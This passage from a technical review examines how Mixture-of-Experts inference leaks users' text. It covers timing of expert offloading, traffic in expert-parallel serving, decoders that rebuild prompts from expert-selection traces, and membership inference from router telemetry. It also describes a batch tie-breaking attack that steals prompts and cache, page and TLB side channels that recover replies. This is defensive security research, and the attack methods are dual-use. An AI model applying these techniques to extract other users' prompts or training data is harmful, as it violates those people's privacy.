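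DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small MoE model, has 26 MoE layers and uses six of 64 experts in each, so a token needs 156 experts. Suppose each expert has 8.65 million 16-bit parameters, or 17.3 MB. Copying one would take about 0.7 ms at 25 GB/s, a plausible speed for a PCIe 4.0 link with a peak of 32 GB/s. Fetching all 156 would take about 108 ms, and a cache that held half of the needed experts would reduce this to about 54 ms. These times are calculated, not measured, and exclude GPU computation time.

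Every miss adds 0.7 ms, so the delay is proportional to the number of misses. A token that finds 60% of its experts in the cache would wait about 43 ms, and one that finds 40% would wait about 65 ms. Timing whole tokens would reveal only the total number of misses per token. Timing each layer separately would reveal how many of the six chosen experts were missing from the cache in each of the 26 layers. Even these counts would reveal much less than the router's full choice, since there are about 75 million ways to pick six experts out of 64 in each layer.

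Moving experts to the GPU takes longer for larger models. *RapidMoE* (2026) reports that moving eight experts for one DeepSeek-V3 layer over PCIe 4.0 takes 12.3 ms. Across all 58 MoE layers, this would add up to about 0.7 seconds per token if the cache never held a needed expert. In tests in *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism*, latency at a 40% hit rate was about 3.8 times that of a GPU large enough to hold the whole model.

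The signal is clearest in decode, when a single request needs only a few experts per layer. If a prompt's tokens were spread evenly across the 64 experts, 32 tokens would together need about 96% of them, and 100 tokens would need practically all. The GPU would then fetch nearly the whole layer for any prompt, so the traffic would be almost fixed. Real routing is less even, so a prompt may leave a few unpopular experts unused. In decode, a large batch of different users' requests would likewise need nearly all the experts.

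### Wrong prefetches

Prefetching hides part of the delay, but the text can also affect the delay through wrong predictions. *BuddyMoE* (2025) reports that after a wrong prediction, the GPU stalls while it fetches the expert it needs, and the unwanted expert uses PCIe bandwidth and may push a useful one out of the cache.

The table gives the calculated effect on timing for one layer from the example above. The token needs six experts, of which three are in the cache, and the program prefetches three more during 1 ms of computation in the previous layer. The calculation assumes that the link finishes any prefetch before it starts transferring the experts that are still missing.

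| Prefetching | Experts copied | Data moved | GPU's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 52 MB | 2.1 ms |
| Three right | 3 | 52 MB | 1.1 ms |
| Two right, one wrong | 4 | 69 MB | 1.8 ms |
| Three wrong | 6 | 104 MB | 3.2 ms |

An observer could tell the first two rows apart by timing the token, but not by counting bytes. Three wrong predictions make the wait longer than it would be without prefetching. Prediction accuracy also depends on the text, because the program predicts from the token's own vectors.

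Lin and colleagues tested this way of predicting experts on their one prompt, and it picked the right expert 84.6% of the time. They logged the predictions without loading the experts, so they did not measure the effect on speed. Even correct prefetching hid only 35% to 49% of the loading time in *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism*.

### Computing experts on the CPU

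The CPU can run a missing expert where it is, so the GPU does not have to fetch it. *Fiddler* (Kamahori, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach because an expert is much larger than its input. An expert in Mixtral consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 352 MB at 16 bits, and took about 50 ms to copy to either of the two GPUs tested. The vector for one token takes up 8 KB. In decode, Fiddler sends this vector to the CPU, which runs the expert and sends the result back.

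Fiddler uses a sample of conversations to find the most popular experts and keeps those on the GPU. When the GPU had room for 56 of Mixtral's 256 experts, the expected hit rate was 25.2%, compared with 21.9% for a random selection. In each layer, at least one result vector has to come back from the CPU unless both of the token's experts are on the GPU. If hits were independent, both would be there about 6% of the time, or in about two of Mixtral's 32 layers. This traffic depends on the text, but each transfer is tiny.

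In prefill, the amount of data also depends strongly on the text. The CPU's time for an expert grows with the number of tokens sent to that expert, while the GPU's time is roughly constant because copying the weights dominates it. For each layer, Fiddler divides the experts between the two so that the slower of them finishes as early as possible. If, for illustration, the CPU needed 10 ms per token, an expert with two tokens would take 20 ms there and one with 40 tokens would take 400 ms, so only the second would be worth copying to the GPU in 50 ms. Its 352 MB of weights would then cross the link because many of the prompt's tokens were routed to it.

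*KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler division, running the shared experts on the GPU and all the other experts on the CPU. For DeepSeek-V3, this leaves 17 billion parameters on the GPU and 654 billion in host memory. In every MoE layer, the GPU sends the tokens' vectors to the CPU, and the CPU sends the combined results back. If each vector crosses once in each direction at 16 bits per number, a token moves about 0.8 MB each way over the 58 MoE layers. Copying its experts' weights to the GPU instead would move about 41 GB. The 0.8 MB is the same whichever experts the router picks, so the amount of traffic depends only on the number of tokens.

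The timing of the results can still vary. In prefill, the CPU's work depends on how the prompt's tokens are spread over the experts, and KTransformers uses different processor instructions for experts with more than four tokens. In decode, each token needs eight experts of equal size, so the CPU does about the same amount of work whichever experts are chosen. KTransformers always delays the results of three of these eight experts by one layer so that the CPU and GPU can work at the same time. This design removes most of the content-dependence from the PCIe link but not from host memory, where the CPU reads different weights for different experts.

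Other hybrid systems still move weights. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) divides current systems into those that fetch every missing expert and those that leave the missing ones to the CPU. *DALI* (2026) describes a mixture in which the GPU takes the experts with the most tokens and the CPU takes the rest. In *DALI*'s tests of such a design, PCIe transfers took up to 78.1% of the running time. The program has to predict both which experts the tokens will need and which will be busy, and two existing prediction methods did this poorly. Both the weights the program moves and its prediction errors depend on the expert load.

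### Hot and cold neurons

Work can also depend on the text in models that are not MoE. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) splits an ordinary model at the level of single neurons, which here means rows or columns of a weight matrix. Many neurons contribute nothing for a given token, and a program can skip them if it predicts which ones they are. A minority are active for most texts. In one layer of OPT-30B, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of all activations, and the most active 20% overlapped by more than 90% across different kinds of task.

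PowerInfer puts these "hot" neurons on the GPU and the "cold" ones in host memory before serving any requests. For each layer, a small predictor picks the neurons that the current input is likely to activate. Of these, the GPU computes the hot ones, and the CPU computes the cold ones and sends its results to the GPU, which adds the two together. No weights cross the link while the model is running. Song, Mi and colleagues treat the overhead of combining the results as the same for every layer, which suggests that the size of the transfer varies little. Its timing can vary more, because the CPU has more to compute when a text activates more cold neurons. The hot neurons carry less information about the user, since they are active for almost any text.

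PowerInfer's choice of cold neurons shows up in the CPU's memory accesses. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) used those accesses to recover the tokens being processed, without needing any PCIe traffic. A design that fetched active neurons to the GPU instead would also reveal the choice of neurons in PCIe traffic. Song, Mi and colleagues adapted an earlier system, DejaVu, to work this way on a consumer GPU, but the transfers slowed it to about the speed of FlexGen.

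### Who could time the misses

A client can measure the time between the tokens of its own reply, and with an expert cache this time includes the delay from cache misses. If the client is the only user, it learns nothing new, because it already has the text. These systems usually have only one user. Sugiura and colleagues, Kamahori and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all tested theirs with one request at a time, as on a personal computer.

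The client could learn about another user only if their requests share a batch or a cache. In a shared batch, the GPU has to fetch every expert that any token needs. In the example with 17.3 MB experts, one token from the client and one from the other user would together need between 156 and 312 experts, depending on how many they have in common. With an empty cache, the pass would take between 108 and 216 ms. A client that sent a known text could in principle tell from the delay whether the other text used similar experts.

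Real differences are probably much smaller. In *MoE expert co-activations*, Cowan recorded which experts Qwen3.5-35B used for 1,000 prompts. Compared with random batches, batches grouped by a general measure of text similarity loaded 12.4% fewer distinct experts, and batches grouped by the recorded expert choices loaded 21.3% fewer. Cowan counted loads from the GPU's memory to its computing units, but in an offloading system the same overlap between prompts' experts would determine how many experts have to cross PCIe.

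A shared cache could also reveal something about an earlier request. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes attacks on services that store the KV cache of common prompt openings and reuse it for all users. An attacker sends candidate prompts and times the first token of each reply. A fast first token means another user's prompt began with the same text. An expert cache would give weaker evidence, because a hit shows only that two texts used the same expert. This evidence would also fade quickly, since a cache that keeps a handful of recent experts per layer replaces most of them within a few tokens.

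A co-tenant cannot time the victim's tokens directly but might detect each transfer through contention on PCIe or in host memory. It could then use the pauses between transfers to tell one layer from the next, which a client that sees only whole tokens cannot do. However, expert loads are hard to observe with the host-memory attack by Song, Cao and colleagues, because that attack depended on sustained writes from the GPU to host memory, while experts travel mostly from host memory to the GPU and in short bursts.

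There appears to be no published attack that recovers private text by timing on-demand expert loading. The closest studies used other signals to detect which experts ran. Ding and colleagues tracked which experts' memory a model used, not the transfers that bring experts to the GPU. *GATEBLEED* (2025) reports an attack that identified with 100% accuracy which of two experts had run on a CPU's matrix unit. That test used a small, purpose-built model in which one expert had 24 layers and the other 10 to 16, whereas the experts in a Mixtral layer are all the same size.

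Attacks on speculative decoding show that someone outside the machine can exploit differences in speed that depend on the text. In speculative decoding, a small model or another fast method proposes several tokens and the main model accepts those it agrees with, so predictable text comes out faster. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that a network observer can identify users' queries from the resulting variation in packet sizes. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes an attacker who searches for text to add to a prompt so that the speed of the reply depends on a secret in the prompt, such as a phone number. With an expert cache, speed depends both on which experts the text needs and on what the cache already held. The same reply could therefore take different amounts of time on different occasions, and an attacker would have to separate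 the effect of the text from that of the cache's earlier contents.

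## How much text can be recovered from expert choices

Traffic that depends on a user's text endangers privacy only if someone can recover the text from the traffic. An observer could recover the most from the complete expert-selection trace, but real traffic usually reveals less, perhaps only which GPUs received data or totals over many tokens.

### Rebuilding passages from a complete trace

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested the complete trace on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model has 24 MoE layers with 32 experts each, and the router picks four experts per token in each layer, so a token's trace is 24 sets of four, or 96 choices. The sets are unordered, so the attacker does not learn which expert scored highest. The attacker also has no access to the scores, the weights or the tokens' vectors.

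The attacker needs examples to learn from. Nuriyev and Kulp assume that the attacker knows how the model splits text into tokens and can run a model of the same family on known text. They did this with 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in passages of 32 tokens. They then used the resulting pairs of text and trace to train decoders, neural networks that turn a trace back into text. They measured accuracy on 10 million other tokens from the same collection.

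Their first decoder is a small three-layer neural network that handles each token separately. From a token's 96 expert choices, it computes a probability for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. Its top guess was right for 63.1% of tokens, and the right token was among its top ten guesses for 84.3%. Ding and colleagues, who obtained expert choices through hardware side channels, had used logistic regression, a simpler method, for this step.

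The second decoder is a transformer, the kind of network that LLMs are built on. It takes the traces of all 32 tokens together and predicts the whole passage, so it can use context. If the neighbouring traces point to "New" and "City", for example, the token between them is probably "York". The decoder's first guess was right for 91.2% of tokens, and its top ten guesses included the right token for 94.8%.

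At 91.2% accuracy, a 32-token passage has about three wrong tokens on average. If errors were independent, only about 5% of passages would have no errors, but errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would raise that share. A reader could understand most passages with three errors, but one wrong token makes a recovered password or account number wrong. Nuriyev and Kulp chose web text partly because it contains passwords and API keys, but the 91.2% is an average over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words, so it doesn't measure how accurately passwords and keys are recovered.

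### Noise, missing layers and other models

To imitate an observer who makes mistakes, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a random fraction of the recorded choices with random experts. Accuracy fell as the fraction rose, but the decoder could still recover text. This is plausible because each token has 96 choices, and a few wrong ones leave the rest intact. However, the test assumes that errors are independent, while a real observer would probably make systematic errors, such as missing a whole layer, confusing two experts on the same GPU or assigning a choice to the wrong token.

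Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure how accuracy changes for texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens. They used all 24 layers because testing fewer would have meant retraining the decoder. They also did not test the decoder on a different model, or on a copy of the same model with its experts renumbered. All their traces came from prefill, so the results do not cover replies produced one token at a time.

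Yang and Liu (2026), in *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, studied a DNA model with 15 billion parameters whose tokens each stand for about five DNA letters. At each of its 24 layers, the router picks two of eight experts for each token. A small network given a token's choices at all 24 layers identified 54% of tokens in species absent from its training data. This is not far below the 63.1% that Nuriyev and Kulp's token-by-token decoder identified, so their result is probably not peculiar to gpt-oss-20b.

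With the expert choices from one layer, accuracy was between 0.7% and 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for always guessing the most common token. A layer has only 28 possible pairs of experts, far too few to tell apart the model's 4,097 tokens. There are no measurements for 2 to 23 layers, so it is unclear how much accuracy would fall for an observer who misses half of the 24 layers.

Yang and Liu also trained a network on the tokens' vectors, which an observer could get only by reading the data. Given a token's vector from any one of the layers they tested, the network identified the token at least 92% of the time. Expert choices therefore reveal much less per layer than the data itself, and an observer needs them from many layers to make up the difference.

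### Bits of routing and bits of text

Nuriyev and Kulp also calculated an upper bound on the information in a token's trace. The number of ways to choose four experts out of 32 is

C(32, 4) = 32! / (4! × 28!) = 35,960.

Telling apart M equally likely possibilities takes log2 M bits, so one layer's choice carries at most log2 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits. For the 24 layers, the bound is

24 × log2 C(32, 4) ≈ 363 bits per token.

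Identifying any token in the vocabulary takes only log2 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits. But a trace contains less than 363 bits of information, because the router doesn't pick all 35,960 sets of experts equally often and its choices at different layers aren't independent.

Nuriyev and Kulp corrected for the first problem by estimating the entropy of each layer's choices from their recorded traces,

H = −Σ p(S) log2 p(S),

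where p(S) is the share of tokens for which the router picked the set S. Added up over the 24 layers, this gives 206 bits. The average is 8.6 bits per layer, as if the router chose evenly among about 380 sets. The sum still counts information more than once when the choice at one layer helps to predict the choice at another, and Nuriyev and Kulp found a lot of such overlap among layers 1 to 7. If two layers always made matching choices, the second would add to the sum but tell the observer nothing new.

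Even a corrected total would overstate how much information the trace contains about the text. The model computes the trace from the text, so apart from small rounding effects the trace cannot contain more information than the text. A passage of 32 tokens contains at most 32 × 17.6 ≈ 564 bits, and ordinary prose contains much less because its words are partly predictable. At 206 bits per token, the passage's trace would come to about 6,600 bits, so most of it must be repetition. The router's choices for a token depend on the tokens before it, so they partly repeat what earlier choices revealed.

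A large bound therefore does not show that text is recoverable. In the DNA model, the bound is 24 × log2 28 ≈ 115 bits, almost ten times the 12 bits needed to identify a token, but the decoder still got 46% of tokens wrong. The evidence that traces reveal text is decoder accuracy. A bound is more useful when it is small, because a signal that carries fewer bits than the text cannot determine the text exactly.

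### Seeing GPUs instead of experts

An observer of expert-parallel traffic may see how many copies of a token's vector each GPU receives, but not which experts process them. The figures below are calculated for gpt-oss-20b, not measured. This model fits on one GPU, so an operator would not need to spread its experts across several, but the figures show how much information is lost when experts share a GPU.

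If eight GPUs hold four experts each, the router's four choices can be divided among the GPUs in C(11, 4) = 330 ways, which reduces the bound to 24 × log2 330 ≈ 201 bits per token. With four GPUs holding eight experts each, there are C(7, 4) = 35 ways, and the bound is about 123 bits. If the software sends only one copy per GPU, the observer learns at most which GPUs were needed.

| What the observer sees for each token and layer | Possible observations per layer | Bound over 24 layers |
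|---|---|---|
| The four experts | 35,960 | 363 bits |
| Number of chosen experts on each of 8 GPUs | 330 | 201 bits |
| Which of 8 GPUs hold a chosen expert | 162 | 176 bits |
| Number of chosen experts on each of 4 GPUs | 35 | 123 bits |
| Which of 4 GPUs hold a chosen expert | 15 | 94 bits |
| Number of chosen experts on one GPU out of 8 | 5 | 56 bits |

The actual information would be lower, because some observations are much more common than others. If the router picked every set of four experts equally often, the counts would carry about 191 bits with eight GPUs and 112 bits with four. Real routing is less even, and choices at different layers carry some of the same information.

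All these bounds are well above 17.6 bits, so they do not rule out recovering the text. No decoder trained on counts per GPU appears to have been published, so the accuracy is unknown. The closest comparison is the DNA model, whose complete trace allowed 54% of tokens to be recovered one at a time. That trace has a bound of 115 bits, similar to the 123 bits for counts on four GPUs, but the vocabulary, training data and kind of text were different. A decoder that uses context might recover some of what grouping hides, as Nuriyev and Kulp's second decoder did with complete traces.

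DeepSeek's decode layout puts one expert on each GPU, so an attacker who can tell which GPU a token is sent to also knows which expert was chosen. Where experts share a GPU, the attacker would have to adapt the decoder after each rebalancing.

Every row of the table also assumes that the observer can tell which transfer belongs to which token. In practice the observer usually sees totals over several tokens, and how much text can be recovered depends heavily on whether those tokens come from one user or many.

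### Sums over one user's tokens

If a server processes a prompt on its own in prefill, the expert load is a sum over that user's tokens and does not show their order. For a prompt of T tokens on gpt-oss-20b, the load in one layer is a list of 32 numbers that add up to 4T, so there are at most C(4T + 31, 31) possible loads. Over the 24 layers, the load gives at most about 82 bits per token for a 32-token prompt, compared with 363 for the complete trace, and only about 6 bits per token for a 1,000-token prompt.

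Since 6 bits per token is less than the 17.6 needed to identify one, the load from a long prompt cannot reveal an arbitrary string of tokens. It could still narrow down ordinary prose, which is much more predictable. The bound per token keeps falling as the prompt gets longer, so summing protects the wording of long texts better than that of short ones.

Researchers have tested sums over one user's tokens several times, and the sums clearly reveal what kind of text the user wrote. The classifiers that identified a prompt's dataset from its raw expert load could also use the prompt's length. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) removed most of this clue by using each expert's share of the load instead of raw counts. In OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers of 64 experts, logistic regression on these shares identified whether a prompt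 involved code, mathematics, a story or a factual question with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. There were only 80 prompts, so the true accuracy could be several points higher or lower. For the DNA model, *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) used the number of tokens each expert received to identify which of 16 organisms a sequence came from, with 54.9% accuracy compared with 6.25% for guessing.

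The load can also reflect small differences in wording. In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that identifies harmful requests from a prompt's expert load in prefill. They estimated this load from the number of threads the GPU started for each expert. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one that differed only in the harmful words. They tested the detector on sets of requests it had not been trained on. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was above 0.91 for all four models, including gpt-oss-20b. Guessing would give 0.5.

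Lv and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to use this signal without seeing users' prompts, so they also tested how much private text it reveals. They wrote medical prompts based on synthetic clinical notes and trained a decoder to rebuild them from the load. The decoder mostly failed, with an F1 score of 0.16 for word overlap between the rebuilt and original prompts, where 1 is perfect. It did not correctly recover any names, dates, ID numbers or medical conditions. A separate classifier could weakly tell whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.746 on types of scenario absent from its training data, but its confident predictions were right only about half the time.

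The test was small and used only one decoder, so a better decoder with more data might recover more. But the result fits the calculation above, since summing over a prompt removes much of the information that Nuriyev and Kulp's decoders had. Someone who can see only the load of a single request would probably learn its subject and something about its purpose, but not its exact wording.

### Sums over many users' tokens

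No one appears to have published an attempt to infer one user's text from the mixed sums that a large service produces. All the tests described above used one text at a time, and Lv and colleagues designed their system to collect measurements separately for each request.

The tokens of one prompt usually share a subject, so when they are added up, the experts characteristic of that subject stand out more clearly as the prompt gets longer. Mixing tokens from unrelated users instead tends to average out the differences between their texts.

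In DeepSeek's decode layout, a batch holds up to about 9,100 tokens. If the 256 experts in a layer were equally popular, each would receive about 284 tokens from a full batch, with a random variation of about 17 either way. One user's token raises eight of these counts by one each, so an observer who sees only how much each GPU receives would have little chance of noticing it in a single layer. Noticing it is much easier for an observer who can also separate the traffic by sending GPU.

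An observer who already suspects a text could combine evidence over many layers and passes. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so a known token would use 464 identifiable experts in one pass. If choices at different layers were independent, the combined load on those experts would be about 1.3 standard deviations above expected. A 100-token reply would provide 100 such passes, which together could be enough to tell whether the suspected text was present. This calculation is optimistic for the observer because choices at different layers are correlated, which makes the background noisier, and because the observer would have to know where the experts are placed and when each pass occurs. Still, it suggests that a large batch protects a text less well if the observer can guess the text.

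The protection also depends on how busy the server is. In decode, experts process few tokens at a time unless a server handles many requests together, as *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) notes. On a lightly used server, the sum may cover only a few users. In prefill, one long prompt can account for most of the load in a pass. If a pass contains a 1,000-token prompt and one token from each of 30 replies, about 97% of the load comes from the prompt, which is close to the case of a single user.

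### Texts that the model was trained on

Routing information can also reveal something about people whose texts a company used for training. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. This matters, for instance, if a hospital fine-tunes a public model by training it further on patients' records.

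In the study by Tan and colleagues, the attacker sends a candidate text to the fine-tuned model and gets back the probability the model assigns to each token. The service also exposes its router telemetry, which is data about expert choices that some operators log for monitoring. From this telemetry, Tan and colleagues used each expert's average routing probability over the text's tokens. The attacker does not know which texts the company trained on, but can fine-tune copies of the public model on similar texts. The attacker knows which texts went into these copies, and can therefore use them to train a classifier that separates training texts from others.

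Tan and colleagues tested three open MoE models, each fine-tuned separately on academic texts, code from GitHub and Wikipedia articles. They measured the share of training texts that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. Using only the model's output probabilities, the attack identified between 67% and 94%. Adding the router telemetry raised this share in all nine combinations of model and domain, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For OLMoE fine-tuned on academic texts, for example, the share rose from 86.9% to 95.3%.

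The gain was still 2.8 to 10.4 points when Tan and colleagues replaced the precise probabilities with the fraction of tokens sent to each expert (the expert's load divided by the length of the text). An observer could in principle estimate this fraction from expert-parallel traffic if the server handled the candidate text alone.

The router does not have to memorise anything for this to work. In one test, when Tan and colleagues kept the router's weights fixed during fine-tuning, the gain was 9.0 points, compared with 8.4 when the router was trained too. Fine-tuning changes the vectors that reach the router, and these changes differ slightly between texts the model was trained on and other texts. The router computes its scores from these vectors, so some of the difference carries over to its choices.

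Adding noise to the telemetry reduced the gain, but only by making the telemetry less useful. At the strongest noise level, the gain fell from 8.4 to 1.6 points, and the correlation between the noisy and true loads fell to 0.59.

This is a smaller privacy risk than reconstructing a prompt, because the attacker must already have the text and most of the attack's success came from the output probabilities. The experiments cover fine-tuning on a few thousand texts, not the much larger collections that developers use to train a model from scratch. Still, they show that an operator who publishes expert loads may reveal information about its training data as well as its users.

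### When sharing a batch is enough

In the cases so far, the observer gets routing information from outside the model's normal output. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that under a different routing rule, a user can learn another user's prompt from the model's output alone.

The usual top-k rule is called token-choice routing. Under expert-choice routing, each expert instead processes only the K tokens in the batch that score highest for that expert. In Yona and colleagues' version, K = B × L × γ / N, where B is the number of texts in the batch, L their length in tokens, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. Every expert then processes the same number of tokens, but one user's tokens can displace another's from an expert's top K by scoring higher.

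To exploit this competition, the attacker fills most of an expert's places with their own tokens, so that the victim's next unknown token falls exactly at the limit. The attacker also adds a guess at that token. If the guess is right, the two tokens have the same score and tie for the last place, and the software breaks the tie by their order in the batch. The attacker submits the batch twice, reversing the order the second time. If the guess was right, the attacker's own output differs between the two runs. Repeating this recovers the prompt token by token.

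Yona and colleagues tested this attack on the first two layers of Mixtral, after replacing its router with an expert-choice router. The victim's messages were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled letter by letter, so each character had only 27 possible values. They recovered 996 of the 1,000 words completely, using about 100 queries to the target model per character.

The attacker needs a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch and a way to place the same victim message in the batch repeatedly. The attacker also has to use the local copy to work out which experts each guess might have used. The number of possible combinations is 2 raised to the product of the number of layers and the number of experts, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and about 10^77 for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues describe the attack as infeasible against real systems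 at present, but they expect that others could make it more efficient.

Current language models mostly do not use this routing rule. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls top-k selection for each token the de facto strategy, and Li also describes token-choice routing as mainstream. Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b all use token choice. The main obstacle to expert choice is that a model writes its reply one token at a time, so an expert cannot compare a token with later ones that do not exist yet, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains. Letting each expert choose from the whole batch instead of one text only partly solves this, according to *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026), because the choice still depends on which other texts are in the batch.

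Two other designs could bring back competition between users. Some token-choice systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts and drop the rest, so one user's tokens could again displace another's. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes expert choice for diffusion language models, which refine all the tokens of a text together rather than in order, so no later tokens are missing when the experts choose. The attack by Yona and colleagues depends on experts choosing from a batch that several users share, so it would not work if the experts in such a model chose separately within each user's text.

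## Learning expert choices by watching memory use

Nuriyev and Kulp logged expert choices inside the software and used them as input to their decoders. Other researchers have obtained expert choices, or similar information, from outside the software and turned it into text. They got this information mainly by finding out which parts of memory a model had used, rather than by measuring traffic between devices.

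### Access patterns and transfer patterns

An access pattern is the record of which memory locations a computation reads, and a transfer pattern is the record of how much data moves between devices and when. In any MoE model, the router's choices change the access pattern because a processor reads the weights of the chosen experts. Those choices change the transfer pattern only if they affect the traffic between devices, as they do when a GPU fetches missing experts from host memory or when different GPUs hold different experts.

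An observer can often detect a memory access after it happens, because the weights that the processor read stay in a cache or in main memory for a while, along with a record of their address. The location of these traces identifies the expert. Without performance counters, an observer has to detect a transfer between devices while it is happening, and learns roughly how much data it carried but not which weights or vectors.

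### Four ways to observe a model on one machine

Ding and colleagues built four side channels and tested them on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose router picks six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. They ran the model on either the CPU or the GPU of a workstation with a 12-core AMD processor and one NVIDIA A6000. The attacker measured the expert load during prefill and the experts chosen for each new token during decode. Ding and colleagues call the second measurement the expert sequence.

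| Processor | Phase | What the attacker measures | Match with the true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Prefill | Contention in the core's caches | Correlation of 0.90 with the load |
| CPU | Decode | Time to read a page of each expert | 99.2% of experts identified |
| GPU | Prefill | Number of threads for each expert | Correlation of 0.99 with the load |
| GPU | Decode | Time to look up each expert's address | 94.3% of experts identified |

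On the CPU, the time an expert takes in prefill is proportional to the number of tokens it receives. The attacker's program runs on the same core, repeatedly refills the core's caches with its own instructions and data, and times each refill. The refill time rises and falls as the model moves from one matrix multiplication to the next, which shows when each expert starts and ends. Monitoring the instruction cache alone missed about 2% of these starts and ends, so the researchers also monitored a second cache.

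When decoding runs on the CPU, the attacker and the victim share one copy of the model's weights in memory. Before each token, the attacker makes the operating system move one page of every expert out of memory. When the model runs an expert, that expert's page is loaded back. The attacker then times a read of each page, and a fast read means the model has just used that expert.

On the GPU, one step of each expert launches more threads when the expert has more tokens, and NVIDIA's profiling tool shows the thread count. For decode, the attacker fills the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache of recently used memory addresses, with other addresses, waits for one token, and then times a read from each expert. This method is less precise because one TLB entry covers a large block of memory, and neighbouring experts share blocks. In one layer, the model used experts 3, 35, 38, 60, 62 and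 63, and the attacker wrongly added expert 61.

The four methods slowed the model by between 1.2% and 7.9%, which a user could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

### Naming an illness and rebuilding a reply

To interpret these measurements, the attacker needs to record which experts the model actually chooses on known texts, a step called profiling. Ding and colleagues trained one model on such records to infer facts about prompts and another to rebuild replies.

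The prompt attack picks the most likely illness from a list of 116, but does not recover the prompt's wording. The researchers filled details such as a patient's age, blood type, illness and insurer into fixed sentences of about 50 tokens, and used 8,000 of these prompts for training and 2,000 for testing. The attack named the right illness 99.8% of the time with either the CPU cache method or the GPU thread counts, and 99.9% of the time with the true loads. Guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The task was easy because the sentences were fixed, so nearly all the variation in the load came from the details the attacker wanted.

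Accuracy was lower for free-form prompts, which a language model wrote as varied descriptions from the same kind of health records. It was 56.5% for short prompts, about 65 times better than guessing, and 68.8% for long ones, compared with 95.4% for fixed sentences that differed from those used in training. Ding and colleagues measured all three figures with the true loads, so they did not test how well a side channel works on free-form text.

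Similar subjects were harder to tell apart. The load on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts differed clearly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, compared with only 85 experts for liver cancer and colon cancer. Accuracy also depended on the model's design. On TinyMixtral, a small model with four experts in each of 12 layers, the attacker gets only 48 loads per prompt, and accuracy on short free-form prompts was 9.5%.

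The reply attack tries to identify every token. A logistic regression predicts each token from the list of experts used for it. On one set of replies, it was right for 93.6% of tokens when given the true expert choices, 92.8% with the CPU side channel and 82.5% with the GPU side channel. The GPU method's error rate of about 6% in identifying experts therefore lowered token accuracy by 11 percentage points.

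These figures are higher than the 63.1% that Nuriyev and Kulp's token-by-token decoder achieved on web text, but Ding and colleagues probably had an easier test. The replies they used contained about 40,000 different tokens, compared with a vocabulary of about 201,000, and their training and test replies came from the same dataset.

Many of the wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home" for "house". The attack also got numbers wrong, changing the year 1999 to 1989 in one rebuilt reply about NVIDIA. This fits the researchers' finding that 333 experts distinguished the word "I" from a semicolon but only 87 distinguished the digits 1 and 2.

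Unfamiliar text also reduced accuracy. Ding and colleagues used three datasets, covering general writing tasks, medical questions and financial questions. When they trained the attack on one dataset and tested it on another, it recovered between 68% and 86% of reply tokens. Training on all three restored recovery to between 91% and 93%, but required about 193 hours of recording. These results again use the true expert choices.

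Finally, the researchers ran other copies of the model on the machine at the same time, as other users might. With three other copies running, the share of experts that the attacker identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. A fourth copy made little difference, because the hardware could run only three at once. Ding and colleagues did not report how many reply tokens the attacker could still recover. A 6% error rate had already lowered token recovery by 11 points, so the loss at 32% would probably be much larger.

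### Which deployments the assumptions exclude

Both decode methods require the attacker to read the same copy of the weights as the victim's program. Two programs under one operating system can share a copy when they load the same model files. Customers in separate virtual machines would normally load separate copies, so an attacker reading one copy would learn nothing about the victim's use of the other. Ding and colleagues include cloud co-tenants among their attackers, but this requirement rules out many of them.

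The cache method requires the attacker to run on the same physical core as the model, so a cloud provider can block it by never letting customers share a core. The method also assumes that the model runs on a single core, but servers that run large models on CPUs usually spread the work over many cores.

The thread-count method requires access to the profiling tool. Ding and colleagues did not need administrator rights to use the tool, but an operator can restrict it. The tool shows which program launched each piece of work, so an attacker can distinguish the victim's program from others on the GPU, but not the users within one program. If a server processes several people's prompts together, the attacker sees only their combined load.

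Batching would affect the decode methods even more, because they detect only whether the model used an expert, not how often, and a large batch uses nearly every expert in a layer regardless of the text.

Profiling requires the attacker to have the same model or a very similar one, which is easy for an open-weight model and much harder for a private one. An attacker without the weights could still send known prompts to the service and record the resulting side-channel data.

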